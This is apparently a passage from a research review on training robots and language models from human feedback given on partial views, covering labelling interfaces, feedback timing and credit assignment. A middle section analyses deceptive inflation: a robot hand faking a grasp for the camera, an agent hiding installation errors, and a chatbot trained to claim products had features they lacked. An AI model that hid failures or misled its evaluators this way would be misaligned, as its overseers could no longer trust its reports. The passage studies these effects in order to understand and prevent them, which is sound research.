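Despite these losses, a person can often see whether a task went well without knowing how the agent controls its motors. The method in Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) relies on this ability. The teacher divides a trajectory into segments and labels each one good or bad, and the program applies that label to every state and action in the segment. Cui and Niekum intended the method for people who do not understand the robot's actions, such as call-centre staff who help a robot remotely, but tested it only in simulation.

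Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, separated the two views more sharply when they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person compared clips of the robot, each about 0.3 seconds long, with a video of the desired movement and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The program learned to predict these ratings from the demonstration video and the robot's own data, which consisted of 11 numbers for its state and 3 for its action.

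This arrangement can even reveal a hidden cause, as long as its effect eventually becomes visible. If the cup teacher watches whole runs and labels those with a slip "bad", the program can learn from the log that low grip force comes before most of the bad endings. The teacher will still praise weak grips that happen to hold. The program could not learn this from the clips that stopped at 7.0 seconds, because the teacher's labels were unrelated to the grip.

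### Adding cameras and measurements

One remedy for a blocked view is another camera. Liang and colleagues tested this on automatic evaluators that had to tell progress from setbacks. Five evaluators that take each camera view as a separate input did better with three views, one of them partly blocked, than with a single clear view. Additional views raised one evaluator's score on the whole benchmark from 0.483 to 0.569, where 1 is perfect. Another evaluator, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. People may combine views better or worse than these models do. An annotation tool built for *PAC Bench* (2025) shows two camera views side by side, but its developers did not measure whether this improved the labels.

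A furnished room can need many cameras. *OmniRobotHome* (2026), which describes a home laboratory with a dense camera array, calculates how many it takes for at least two to see each joint of a person's body. Fewer than 10 cameras covered nearly all the joints when nothing was in the way, but with furniture it took 19 to cover 95%. Grip force is not directly visible, however many cameras there are.

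For force, the interface could display a sensor reading beside the video. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested something similar, using scores instead of physical measurements. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of clips. One group of 39 people also saw the points earned in each clip, a group of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the clips. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but the preferences of both groups who saw them followed the displayed quantity significantly more closely than the control group's did. Reward functions learned from these preferences also led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every dataset size.

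The experiment shows that extra information on screen can change people's judgments and improve what an agent learns from them. But the displayed numbers were calculated from the true reward function, which is unavailable in most real uses. A graph of grip force would need only the log, and a line marking the minimum safe grip would help teachers who don't know how much force a cup needs. If the arm has no force sensor, the graph could show the command sent to the gripper instead.

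Slow motion is easier to provide, but it adds no information. It can help the teacher see an event that was too quick to notice at normal speed, but not one that fell between frames. Capturing that would require a faster camera. None of these experiments measured how slow motion affects labels.

### Letting the teacher say "cannot tell"

An interface that accepts only "good" and "bad" forces the teacher to guess when unsure. Kadokawa and colleagues tested a third option with five people and 105 video comparisons of the four-legged robot. A reference video showed the desired posture, and participants chose which of two clips was closer to it or answered "Can't decide". They answered "Can't decide" for about 60% of the most closely matched pairs and never for pairs that differed widely. When they did choose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

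The clips were similar, so the participants were uncertain and knew they were. But a teacher who has never heard of weak grips will confidently answer "good" for the cup. The "cannot tell" option only helps if teachers know what the recording leaves out, so the instructions should tell them that some grips are weak and that the video doesn't show which. If a teacher then answers "cannot tell" every time, the researcher gets no information about the grip, but no false information either, and learns that the question needs a sensor.

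How the program handles these answers also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded them, while Kadokawa and colleagues used them to predict which pairs people could judge, then asked about those more often. *CLARIFY* (2025) also selects clearer pairs, which made its human labels more accurate. But this kind of selection will not remove pairs that are easy to judge but mislead everyone who sees them.

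*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) presents a benchmark of questions about videos. Two annotators independently tried to answer each question from what they could see. If neither could, they marked the question as a case for abstention. If their answers conflicted, a senior expert decided whether the evidence was insufficient. None of the 27 automatic evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most of those that compared two images at a time reported progress even when the views showed nothing of the task.

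### When the teacher sees more than the agent

The teacher often sees something that the agent cannot, though Lang and colleagues assume that only the teacher has a partial view. In *MV-UMI* (2025), a robot with only a wrist camera usually picked up a bottle but often failed to place it in a rack, because it could not see which side had the empty slot. A camera elsewhere in the room showed the slot. A teacher watching that camera's video might call the robot's choice careless, although the robot could not have known which side to choose.

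If two states give the agent the same observation and it has no memory to tell them apart, it must act the same way in both. Suppose the agent can't see the empty slot, which is on the left in half the runs. Whichever side the agent places the bottle on, the teacher will label the action "good" half the time and "bad" half the time, so more labels will not favour either side. It would help the agent to turn its wrist and look for the slot, but a teacher who already knows where the slot is may label this a waste of time.

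*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) found a similar loss in simulated tasks, where agents received less reward when they learned from an expert who saw more than they did. Giving the agent rules about the task reduced the loss, and memory also helped in some tasks. For instance, a robot with memory could use a slot it had seen earlier.

The teacher can also learn what the agent is missing. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), some robot learners lacked information essential to the task. Giving feedback to their teachers did not help the robots learn it, but it gave the teachers a more accurate idea of what the robots could do.

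With a recording, the interface can show the agent's own camera image beside the view of the room. The teacher can then judge from the room view whether the run succeeded, and separately judge from the agent's view whether its choice was reasonable. If the cup arm has no force sensor, for example, the teacher can mark the slip as a failure without penalizing the arm for not detecting its weak grip.

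## What training does with judgments made on a partial view

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by showing a person two short clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. One agent, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In a flat image with few depth cues, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

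Mistaken judgments can do more harm once an agent trains on them. The cup teacher who cannot see the grip mislabels the 20% of runs in which the grip happens to be weak. If weak grips earn the same praise as firm ones and are easier to achieve, training on those labels may make most grips weak.

### The score that training maximises

Lang and colleagues' model of the teacher's partial view explains what happened to the hand. Let G_obs(τ) be the perceived return of a run τ, which is the average return under the teacher's belief about what happened. When comparing two recordings, the teacher is more likely to choose the one with the higher G_obs. Standard training assumes that the teacher saw everything, so it treats these choices as evidence about the true return G. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons the program learns G_obs instead, up to a constant that doesn't affect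 the policy. The proof requires that a given state always looks the same to the teacher.

A policy π therefore has two scores:

J(π) = the average of G(τ) over the policy's runs,

J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(τ) over the same runs.

The teacher wants a high J, but training selects for a high J_obs. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, and the teacher is 90% sure that an apparent grasp is real. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails visibly, while the camera trick always produces an apparent grasp but never a real one. The honest policy has J = 0.6 and J_obs = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The trick has J = 0 and J_obs = 0.9, so training selects the trick.

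Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons, without a reward model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A teacher with a partial view can overestimate or underestimate a run. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)),

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)).

Averaging over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy π_ref if it makes the teacher overestimate more and also looks better:

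Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

It shows *overjustification* if it makes the teacher underestimate less but does worse in truth:

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

A robot arm delivering a cup would show deceptive inflation if it turned its back to the camera whenever the cup slipped. It would show overjustification if it stopped every few steps to hold the cup up to the camera, and so delivered it late. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

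Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. A policy can also gain by hiding bad outcomes it did not cause. Overestimation alone does not make a policy a bad choice, since even the best available policy may look better than it is.

The main theorem concerns a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. Compared with a truly best policy that is not also best by J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity, which follows from the definitions:

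Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from the truly best policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which means Ē⁺ has risen or Ē⁻ has fallen.

### When hiding an error pays

One of Lang and colleagues' two software-installation examples illustrates deceptive inflation. The teacher reads a log file, which may leave out some of what happened. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. It earns 10 points if the CUDA installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If it does and the installation fails, it loses a further r points because the teacher dislikes hidden errors.

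If the file records the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. Let h be the probability that the teacher gives to a hidden failure. A visible error lowers the score by 5, while silence lowers it by h(5 + r) on average. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

h(5 + r) < 5, or h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6 (about 83%), so even a teacher who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure will reward hiding. A teacher who minds hidden errors more needs less suspicion to prevent them. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%.

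Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r = 1 and h = 0.5. The returns are then as follows:

| Plan after installing the drivers | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent that shows its errors would be best for the teacher, but training selects the one that hides them. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated teacher's choices, the agent switched between the two plans where the formula predicted it would.

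Making the teacher more suspicious does not always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the teacher is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1 but appears to the teacher to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors left visible is worth −2.5 and appears so. Training then leads to overjustification, selecting an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything.

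A teacher with h below 5/6 would get the hidden attempt instead. No level of suspicion would make the agent stop, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. If it fails, it leaves the same file that stopping would, and if it works, it leaves a visible success.

### When proof costs more than it is worth

In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Here the ordinary installation command prints only errors, so if nothing is printed, the teacher can't tell whether the installation succeeded or the agent never tried. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. The agent can also print a long report that proves the installation succeeded, but this annoys the teacher and loses r points.

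Let d be the probability that the teacher gives to a quiet success when the file is silent. Doing nothing then appears to be worth 5d. If the installation succeeds with probability p, trying with the long report is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), and the teacher sees its full value. Doing nothing looks better when

d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. A teacher who sees no output and puts the chance that NumPy was installed above 0.3 gets an agent that skips the installation and is credited for it anyway. A teacher who puts the chance below 0.3 gets an agent that writes long reports. Neither gets the ordinary quiet installation, although it is the best plan, with a true value of 2 compared with 1.5 for the long report. This is because a quiet installation looks the same as doing nothing when it works, but shows an error when it fails.

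### Recovering the true reward when the beliefs are known

The training program could do better if it knew the teacher's beliefs. It would search for a return function whose averages under those beliefs explain the teacher's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the functions that fit are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant. G′ can be any function that is a sum of rewards for individual states and whose average under the teacher's belief is zero for every recording. They call the set of such functions the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a harmless constant.

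The ambiguity is zero in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, because there the teacher cannot tell whether the agent turned off error messages before a successful installation. Suppose the teacher considers the two cases equally likely. Success is really worth 10 points in both. If it were instead worth 110 with the messages off and −90 with them on, the average would still be 10, and the teacher would make the same choices. But an agent trained on those values would always turn off the error messages.

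Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated teacher in four versions of the two examples. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. A program that knew the teacher's beliefs chose the right one in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. They also give an example in which a return function fits all the feedback but leads to a worse policy than standard training would.

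If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But the program still needs a good approximation of what the teacher believes.

### Describing beliefs by features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a simpler way to describe a teacher's beliefs. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and that the return of a trajectory is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. The teacher applies the same values to the features they believe are present. If the program can account for the teacher's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute the praise to holding the ball instead of to blocking the camera.

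The cup example has two features, holding the cup and having a firm grip. Let their values be a and b. On an ordinary video the teacher sees that the arm is holding the cup and thinks there is an 80% chance that the grip is firm, so the score is

a + 0.8b = 0.6.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and more videos of the same kind only repeat it. Suppose the teacher also sees a few recordings with a force reading that shows a weak grip, and scores them −1. Then a = −1, and the first equation gives b = 2. A firm grip is therefore worth −1 + 2 = 1 and a weak one −1, which are the true values. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ambiguity disappears like this. This happens, in particular, when the teacher's beliefs across all the recordings vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur.

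A small number of expensive recordings with extra sensors could therefore be useful, even if most of the training data is ordinary video. But this works only if the program has the teacher's estimate of how many grips are firm. If the program uses 80% when the teacher thought 60%, it will calculate the wrong value for a firm grip.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features a person uses, let alone their strengths. They prove that the program does not need an exact model if it has a broader, complete one that can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the exact model allows. They suggest adapting large AI models to provide this broader model, because researchers can already translate some of these AI models' internal signals into concepts that people recognise. They did not test this preliminary proposal.

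The reward model can also have a partial view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that two histories can end in the same observation but imply different probabilities for the hidden state. A reward model that reads only the latest image would have to give both histories the same score, however good the teacher's labels were. For the cup arm, a model that also read the earlier gripper commands could distinguish a weak grip from a firm one. The paper estimates these probabilities from the history. Errors in such estimates can grow over time, and the paper's guarantee holds only under conditions that prevent this.

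### Premises of the argument

The argument that training will reward an agent for hiding its failures depends on three premises about teachers and training:

1. A teacher's belief about a given recording does not change when the policy changes.
2. Teachers do not become suspicious enough to stop rewarding the behaviour.
3. Training can find a policy that hides failures.

### Whether the teacher's belief stays fixed

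In Lang and colleagues' model, the teacher's belief depends on the recording but not on the policy that produced it. If the teacher instead knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. For example, if the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, this teacher knows that silence means failure and scores the recording accordingly. Lang and colleagues consider such a teacher unrealistic, since someone who knew this much could calculate how good the policy was without watching it.

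Real teachers are probably somewhere in between. The people who trained the virtual dog, for instance, took its earlier behaviour into account. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that a teacher's judgment also depends on what they think the agent can do. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In its example, a car can take a fast road along the edge of a cliff or a slower, safer one. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver, but a teacher who overestimates the car's abilities may train it to take a road it cannot drive safely. In simulated experiments, agents usually performed best when the teacher's belief about their abilities was close to the one the theory recommends.

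This weakens the premise but doesn't reverse the conclusion, because a teacher's belief may change during training and still be wrong, and it may also change in the agent's favour. Lang and colleagues assume that the agent influences the teacher only through the state of the environment, but a language model can tell the teacher that the work went well.

### Whether suspicion stops the behaviour

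A teacher will become suspicious of silent log files only after finding out about some of the hidden failures. The files don't show these failures, but the teacher may notice one later when a program that needs CUDA won't run. Even then, with r = 1, hiding failures benefits the agent until the teacher believes that more than five in six silent files conceal a failure.

Suspicion can also fail for a reason unrelated to its strength. Lang and colleagues describe a case, similar to the robot hand, in which no way of choosing between recordings would lead to the best policy. Suppose a real grasp and a fake one look identical, and real attempts sometimes fail visibly. If the teacher prefers apparent grasps to visible failures, the agent learns to fake the grasp, because faking never visibly fails. If the teacher prefers visible failures, the agent learns not to grasp at all.

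The OpenAI researchers noticed the trick and changed the picture so that a real grasp looked different from a faked one. For a suspicious teacher, this is better than marking down every apparent grasp. But someone first has to discover what the agent is doing, which is harder when the evidence is in a gripper command or a discarded error message.

### Whether training finds the behaviour

The theorem describes the policy with the highest J_obs but does not guarantee that training will reach it. The CUDA example has only six sensible policies to compare. During training, a real agent has to try something like hiding before the teacher can reward it, and this may be difficult for an agent that cannot tell what the camera sees.

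Some agents have found such behaviour. The robot hand did so without any instruction to deceive. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each model's output from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly improved correctness. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from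 41% to 65%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. According to a reader's comment on the critics' LessWrong post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen has defended the set-up as realistic. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study may still show that people under time pressure miss errors in the answers of a badly trained model, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

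The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues provides better evidence. As they trained a chatbot on immediate judgments, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the true value of its advice fell, eventually below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When people later tested the chatbots, their first ratings correlated significantly with how good their decisions were for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate judgments.

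These models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, but the experiment shows that training can produce misleading behaviour without any instruction to mislead. It is weaker evidence about whether teachers would eventually become suspicious, because the judge during training was a language model that did not learn from the chatbot's earlier false claims, and each of the 200 human testers met one chatbot in a single scenario. To test that, researchers would need the same people to judge an agent repeatedly as it trained, and to discover some of its hidden failures along the way.

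## Matching a critique to the actions it concerns

When a teacher presses "bad" as the cup slips, the program receives the time and the verdict, but not which action the verdict is about. It has to solve two problems before it can train on this feedback. Temporal alignment means finding which steps of the log were on screen when the teacher made the judgment. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier steps caused what the teacher saw, and the program can get this wrong even when the alignment is exact.

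### From a press to a step

To align a critique with the log, the program goes through five operations:

1. Put the recording and the log on one clock. If the video starts half a second after the log, add half a second to every video time.
2. Turn the frame number into a time. At 30 frames a second, frame n appears at n/30 seconds. If the camera dropped frames, use the timestamps stored with them instead.
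3. Subtract the delay between the event and the judgment, which includes any lag in the display and the teacher's reaction time.
4. Turn the time into a step. At 10 steps a second, multiply by 10 and round down.
5. Give the label to that step, to a window of steps around it, or to several steps with different weights.

The shared clock matters most in long recordings. A camera clock that runs 0.1% fast is off by 0.012 seconds at the end of the cup episode and by 0.6 seconds, or six steps, after ten minutes.

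Suppose the teacher pauses the cup video on frame 244 and clicks "bad". The frame appears at 244/30 = 8.13 seconds, which falls in step 81. Because the video is paused, there is no reaction time to subtract. The slip began one step earlier, on frame 240, but it may have taken a few frames to become obvious. The action at step 80 also produces the state that the camera records at step 81, so a program should go back one step from a bad frame to find the action just before it.

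A live press is less precise. If the teacher presses at 8.5 seconds and the delay is between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the event happened between 7.7 and 8.3 seconds, which covers steps 77 to 82. If every delay in the range is equally likely, each of the six steps gets one sixth of the label, so half of it goes to steps 77 to 79, before the cup had visibly slipped.

### Modelling the teacher's delay

MacGlashan and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical delay in human feedback. This delay matters more when the agent acts quickly. *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) describes the simplest version of TAMER, which applies each piece of feedback to the last state and action. This suits a slow game, where the teacher can respond before the next move. For a faster agent, TAMER divides the feedback among recent steps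 according to a probability distribution.

Let p be the time of the press, t_k the time at which step k starts, and F(u) the probability that the delay is at most u seconds. The weight of step k is the probability that the teacher was reacting to something during that step:

w_k = F(p − t_k) − F(p − t_{k+1}).

The press at 8.5 seconds concerns step 80 only if the delay is between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. If all delays from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds are equally likely, the probability of this is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. A distribution with a peak in the middle would give more weight to steps 79 and 80.

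The program can then use the weights in two ways. It can divide the verdict, so that −1 becomes six labels of −1/6, or it can label all six steps −1 and count each as one sixth of an example. After a single press, the first method rates each action as slightly bad, while the second rates each as fully bad, but on so little evidence that later labels can easily outweigh it.

COACH instead goes back a fixed number of steps, d, and uses an *eligibility trace* to let the feedback affect still earlier actions. The trace e is a running total of the changes that would make recent actions more likely, and it fades by a factor λ at every step:

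e ← λe + ∇ log π(a_{t−d} | s_{t−d}),

θ ← θ + α · f · e.

The feedback f therefore affects the action d steps ago at full strength, the action before it at strength λ, the one before that at λ², and so on. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds covered about 6 to 24 actions. Their system keeps several traces that fade at different rates, and the trainer chooses which one a piece of feedback uses, so some feedback can affect only the latest actions and other feedback a long stretch of them.

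With d = 5 and λ = 0.9 in the cup example, a press at 8.5 seconds has its full effect on step 80 and about a third of that effect on step 70. But a teacher who reacts in only 0.3 seconds will press at 8.3 seconds, and COACH will then start from step 78. The trace only runs backwards, so the press will have no effect on the action at step 80.

Both methods let a teacher strengthen a judgment by pressing several times, but the later presses can be matched to later steps. If the teacher presses at 8.5, 8.7 and 8.9 seconds, the same delay model would match the third press to steps 81 to 86 and miss step 80. The program could avoid this by treating the presses as one strong judgment made at the time of the first press.

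### How playback changes the delay

Slowing a video down also shrinks the delay, as measured in the robot's time:

event time = playback position − playback speed × reaction delay.

When the video plays at half speed, a teacher's delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds covers only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds of the robot's behaviour, so the range of possible event times is three steps long instead of six. A teacher who reacts half a second after seeing the slip will press when the video is at 8.25 seconds instead of 8.5. The review tool has to store the playback speed with each press, or the program will move this label back too far.

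On a second viewing, the teacher knows the slip is coming and can press exactly when it begins. If the program still subtracts 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the label will move from 8.0 seconds to between 7.2 and 7.8, entirely before the slip. The teacher may even press early. Knox and colleagues told the students in their pilot study to be quick without worrying about pressing immediately, but not to judge an action they expected but had not yet seen. For a recording, it would be safer to let the teacher drag the mark to the right frame after pressing.

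### What a shifted label does to learning

Chisari and colleagues, whose teachers pressed a button at the start and end of each mistake, blamed small timing errors for part of their weak results. For example, suppose a robot taking 10 steps per second behaves badly for one second, and both presses come half a second late. The first five steps of the mistake keep the label "good", and the first five good steps after it are labelled "bad". Because this training method imitates steps labelled "good" and ignores those labelled "bad", the robot learns half of the mistake. If the mistake had lasted five seconds, with the same delay, the robot would have learned only five of its 50 steps.

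More labels would not remove the effect of a constant delay. If the delay varies and the program corrects for its average, the errors will partly cancel out.

The damage also depends on how quickly the right action changes. While the arm carries the cup steadily, the state and action at step 78 are almost the same as at step 82, so moving a label between them makes little difference. But if the gripper opens by mistake at step 80 and closes again at step 81, moving the label from step 80 to step 81 penalises the correction instead of the mistake. Researchers could measure this effect by shifting the accurately placed labels in a log by one, two or five steps and training a separate agent on each version.

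### Selecting a stretch of the robot's path

Reaction time no longer matters if the teacher selects part of a recording after watching it. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control on a Mobile Robot* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) describes such an interface, called Focused Feedback for Mobile Robot Policies (F3MRP). It displays the robot's path. The teacher selects a stretch of the path, and the program applies the feedback to the corresponding data points.

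The system keeps two matching records of the run. One contains the robot's position and heading, (x, y, θ), and the other contains its observations and actions, (z, a). If Φ is the set of points that the teacher selects, the program looks up the same points in the second record:

{x, y, θ}_Φ → {z, a}_Φ.

The teacher can therefore judge a curve on the screen without looking at the commands that produced it. This helps when a robot chooses actions too fast for a person to judge one at a time.

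The teacher can mark the selected stretch as good, in which case the program adds its data points to the training set unchanged. To correct the stretch, the teacher chooses an *advice-operator*, a function that changes the recorded data by a rule. An operator for "grip harder" might be

f(z, a) = (z, a + 2 newtons),

which the program would apply to every selected step. The teacher says what kind of change is needed, and the program calculates a new action for each point. In some of the tests, the robot chose its actions by averaging those of nearby points in the training set, so the corrected points took effect as soon as the program added them.

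In her earlier thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* (2009), Argall gives another reason for correcting past runs. The robot does not have to return to the state where it made the mistake, which would be difficult for a mobile robot and often impossible.

Argall and colleagues found that feedback improved performance more than additional demonstrations did, and with smaller datasets. Feedback also produced data from different situations, because it starts from those the robot itself gets into, which a good demonstrator may never encounter. In *Mobile robot motion control from demonstration and corrective feedback* (2010), the same researchers tested corrections on a Segway robot and got results similar to or better than those from more demonstrations. But in the 2012 work, one of the researchers was the teacher, so it is unclear how well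 an untrained person would do. The comparison with demonstrations also doesn't show whether selecting a path is better than other ways of matching a critique to actions.

A path works less well for the cup arm, because if the arm stands still while its gripper closes, every step of the grip falls on the same point. Two different moments also share a point wherever a path crosses itself. A timeline beside the path would let the teacher tell these moments apart.

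Selecting a stretch of actions does not fully solve credit assignment. The label "good" can apply to every selected point, but a score of 6 out of 10 for the whole stretch does not show which actions contributed to it. Argall and colleagues note that dividing a single value among some of the steps makes it harder to connect the feedback to the data, and compare this to passing a reward back to earlier actions.

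### Reaching the weak grip

The live press covers steps 77 to 82 and the paused frame falls in step 81, so neither includes the weak grip at step 40. No plausible reaction time accounts for the remaining four seconds, because the teacher was reacting to the slip rather than the grip.

A slowly fading eligibility trace could reach back to the weak grip at step 40. With λ = 0.99, that action would receive 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of the blame given to step 80. But every step in between would receive more, and the weak grip would get only about 1.2% of the total. The trace is based on the assumption that recent actions are more likely to be responsible, but here the earlier action was.

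The interface could instead prompt the teacher for the cause. After marking the slip, the teacher would rewind and mark the moment when things first went wrong. If the recording includes a graph of grip force, the teacher could label the right step. With only the video, the teacher may say "cannot tell" or choose a visible but harmless event, such as a sharp turn at step 70. An option to mark the effect without giving a cause would reduce the pressure to guess.

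Labelling a longer segment requires less knowledge. If the teacher marks everything from step 40 to step 80 as bad, the label covers the weak grip and 40 other actions, most of which only moved the cup towards its destination. The weak grip gets 1/41, or about 2.4%, of the blame. Good labels on the same carrying movements in successful runs can correct this, so segment labels need to come from successes as well as failures.

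A program can also learn which actions lead to slips from many episodes. Suppose the teacher marks only the slips, and the program treats each one as a reward of −1. The arm grips weakly in 20% of runs. A weak grip leads to a slip 90% of the time and a firm one 2% of the time, always 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns at step 40 are

Q(weak) = −0.9 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ −0.60,

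Q(firm) = −0.02 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ −0.01.

The average over both grips is V ≈ −0.13, so the weak grip has an advantage of about −0.47. At step 60, the expected return after a weak grip is lower still, about −0.74. But if the arm can only choose which way to carry the cup then, and this doesn't affect the slip, every action has the same expected return and an advantage of zero. The program therefore attributes the low return to the grip and not the carrying. If the arm sometimes tightens its grip at step 60 and saves the cup, the program can also learn that tightening helps.

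For this to work, the log must record how firmly the arm grips, and the runs must include both weak and firm grips. If the arm only grips weakly when the cup is wet, the program cannot separate the effect of the water from that of the grip. Adding up human feedback over an episode also brings back the risk that an agent will repeat a praised action to collect more praise. Marking only the slips avoids that risk, but an agent might then learn never to pick up the cup.

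### Tying comments to steps

A comment can name the cause, but the program still has to find the step the teacher meant. If the agent waits for a comment after every action, the order of the conversation usually shows which step it was. A comment on a playing video is harder to place. Suppose the teacher says "the grip was too loose when it picked up the cup" between 8.6 and 11.0 seconds into the video. Matching the comment by time would select steps 86 to 109, but the teacher is describing step 40.

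One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to score every step by both:

weight of step k ∝ T_k × M_k,

where T_k depends on when the teacher spoke and M_k on how well the step matches the description. For a comment as specific as this one, the match should count for much more than the timing. For "that was bad", there is no description to match, and the program has only the timing.

To find the pick-up, the program needs the log described in similar terms. It could look for when the gripper closes around an object, or use event marks like those in *Event2Reward*. But machine-made descriptions can be as doubtful as the arm labels in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, and a program searching them for "folding the sleeve" could easily find the wrong part of the log.

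Some comments refer to actions that did not happen. If the teacher says "it should have tightened its grip", no step in the log will match. The program has to find the steps at which the arm could have tightened its grip and doing so would have helped, which again requires credit assignment. Other comments use words such as "from the start" or "again", which refer to several moments at once. Before training on its interpretation, the program could highlight the steps it has chosen and ask the teacher to confirm or move them.

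*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a paper from the company Gensyn, describes a related problem in language models. It examines a method that gives a model helpful text, such as a hint or feedback on an earlier attempt, and then trains the model to do as well without it. Much of this text describes a good solution or points out an error without following the model's own reasoning step by step. Gensyn reports that a common failure is that the model copies the assisted answer's style instead of its reasoning.

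By analogy, a robot may learn more from "the grip at 4.0 seconds was too weak" than from "a good robot holds cups firmly", although both are true. But this evidence comes from language models' written reasoning, and a robot that learns from comments on a video may fail in other ways.

### Inferring actions that nobody logged

Even a perfectly placed critique needs an action to attach to. When only a video is available, an inverse dynamics model can estimate the action from the images before and after it:

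p(a_k | o_k, o_{k+1}),

where o_k is the image at the start of step k. For step 40 of the cup video, the model would compare frames 120 and 123. It learns to do this from other recordings in which the actions are known. The program can then attach critiques to the estimated actions.

An error in the estimate changes what the program learns from a critique. Suppose the model estimates that a weak grip was firm, and the teacher blames the grip after the cup slips. The teacher has chosen the right moment and judged it correctly, but the program learns that a firm grip was bad.

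The overall effect on 1,000 runs depends on how often this happens. Take the same slip rates as before, and suppose that the model recognises half of the weak grips and mistakes 10% of the firm grips for weak ones:

| Source of the actions | "Weak" grips | Slips after them | "Firm" grips | Slips after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True log | 200 | 90% | 800 | 2% |
| Inverse dynamics model | 180 | 51% | 820 | 13% |

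The program would still find that weak grips are worse, but the difference would shrink from 88 percentage points to 38. In 90 runs, it would attribute a slip to a firm grip when the grip was really weak. If weak and firm grips looked identical and the model always predicted the more common one, the program would find no weak grips.

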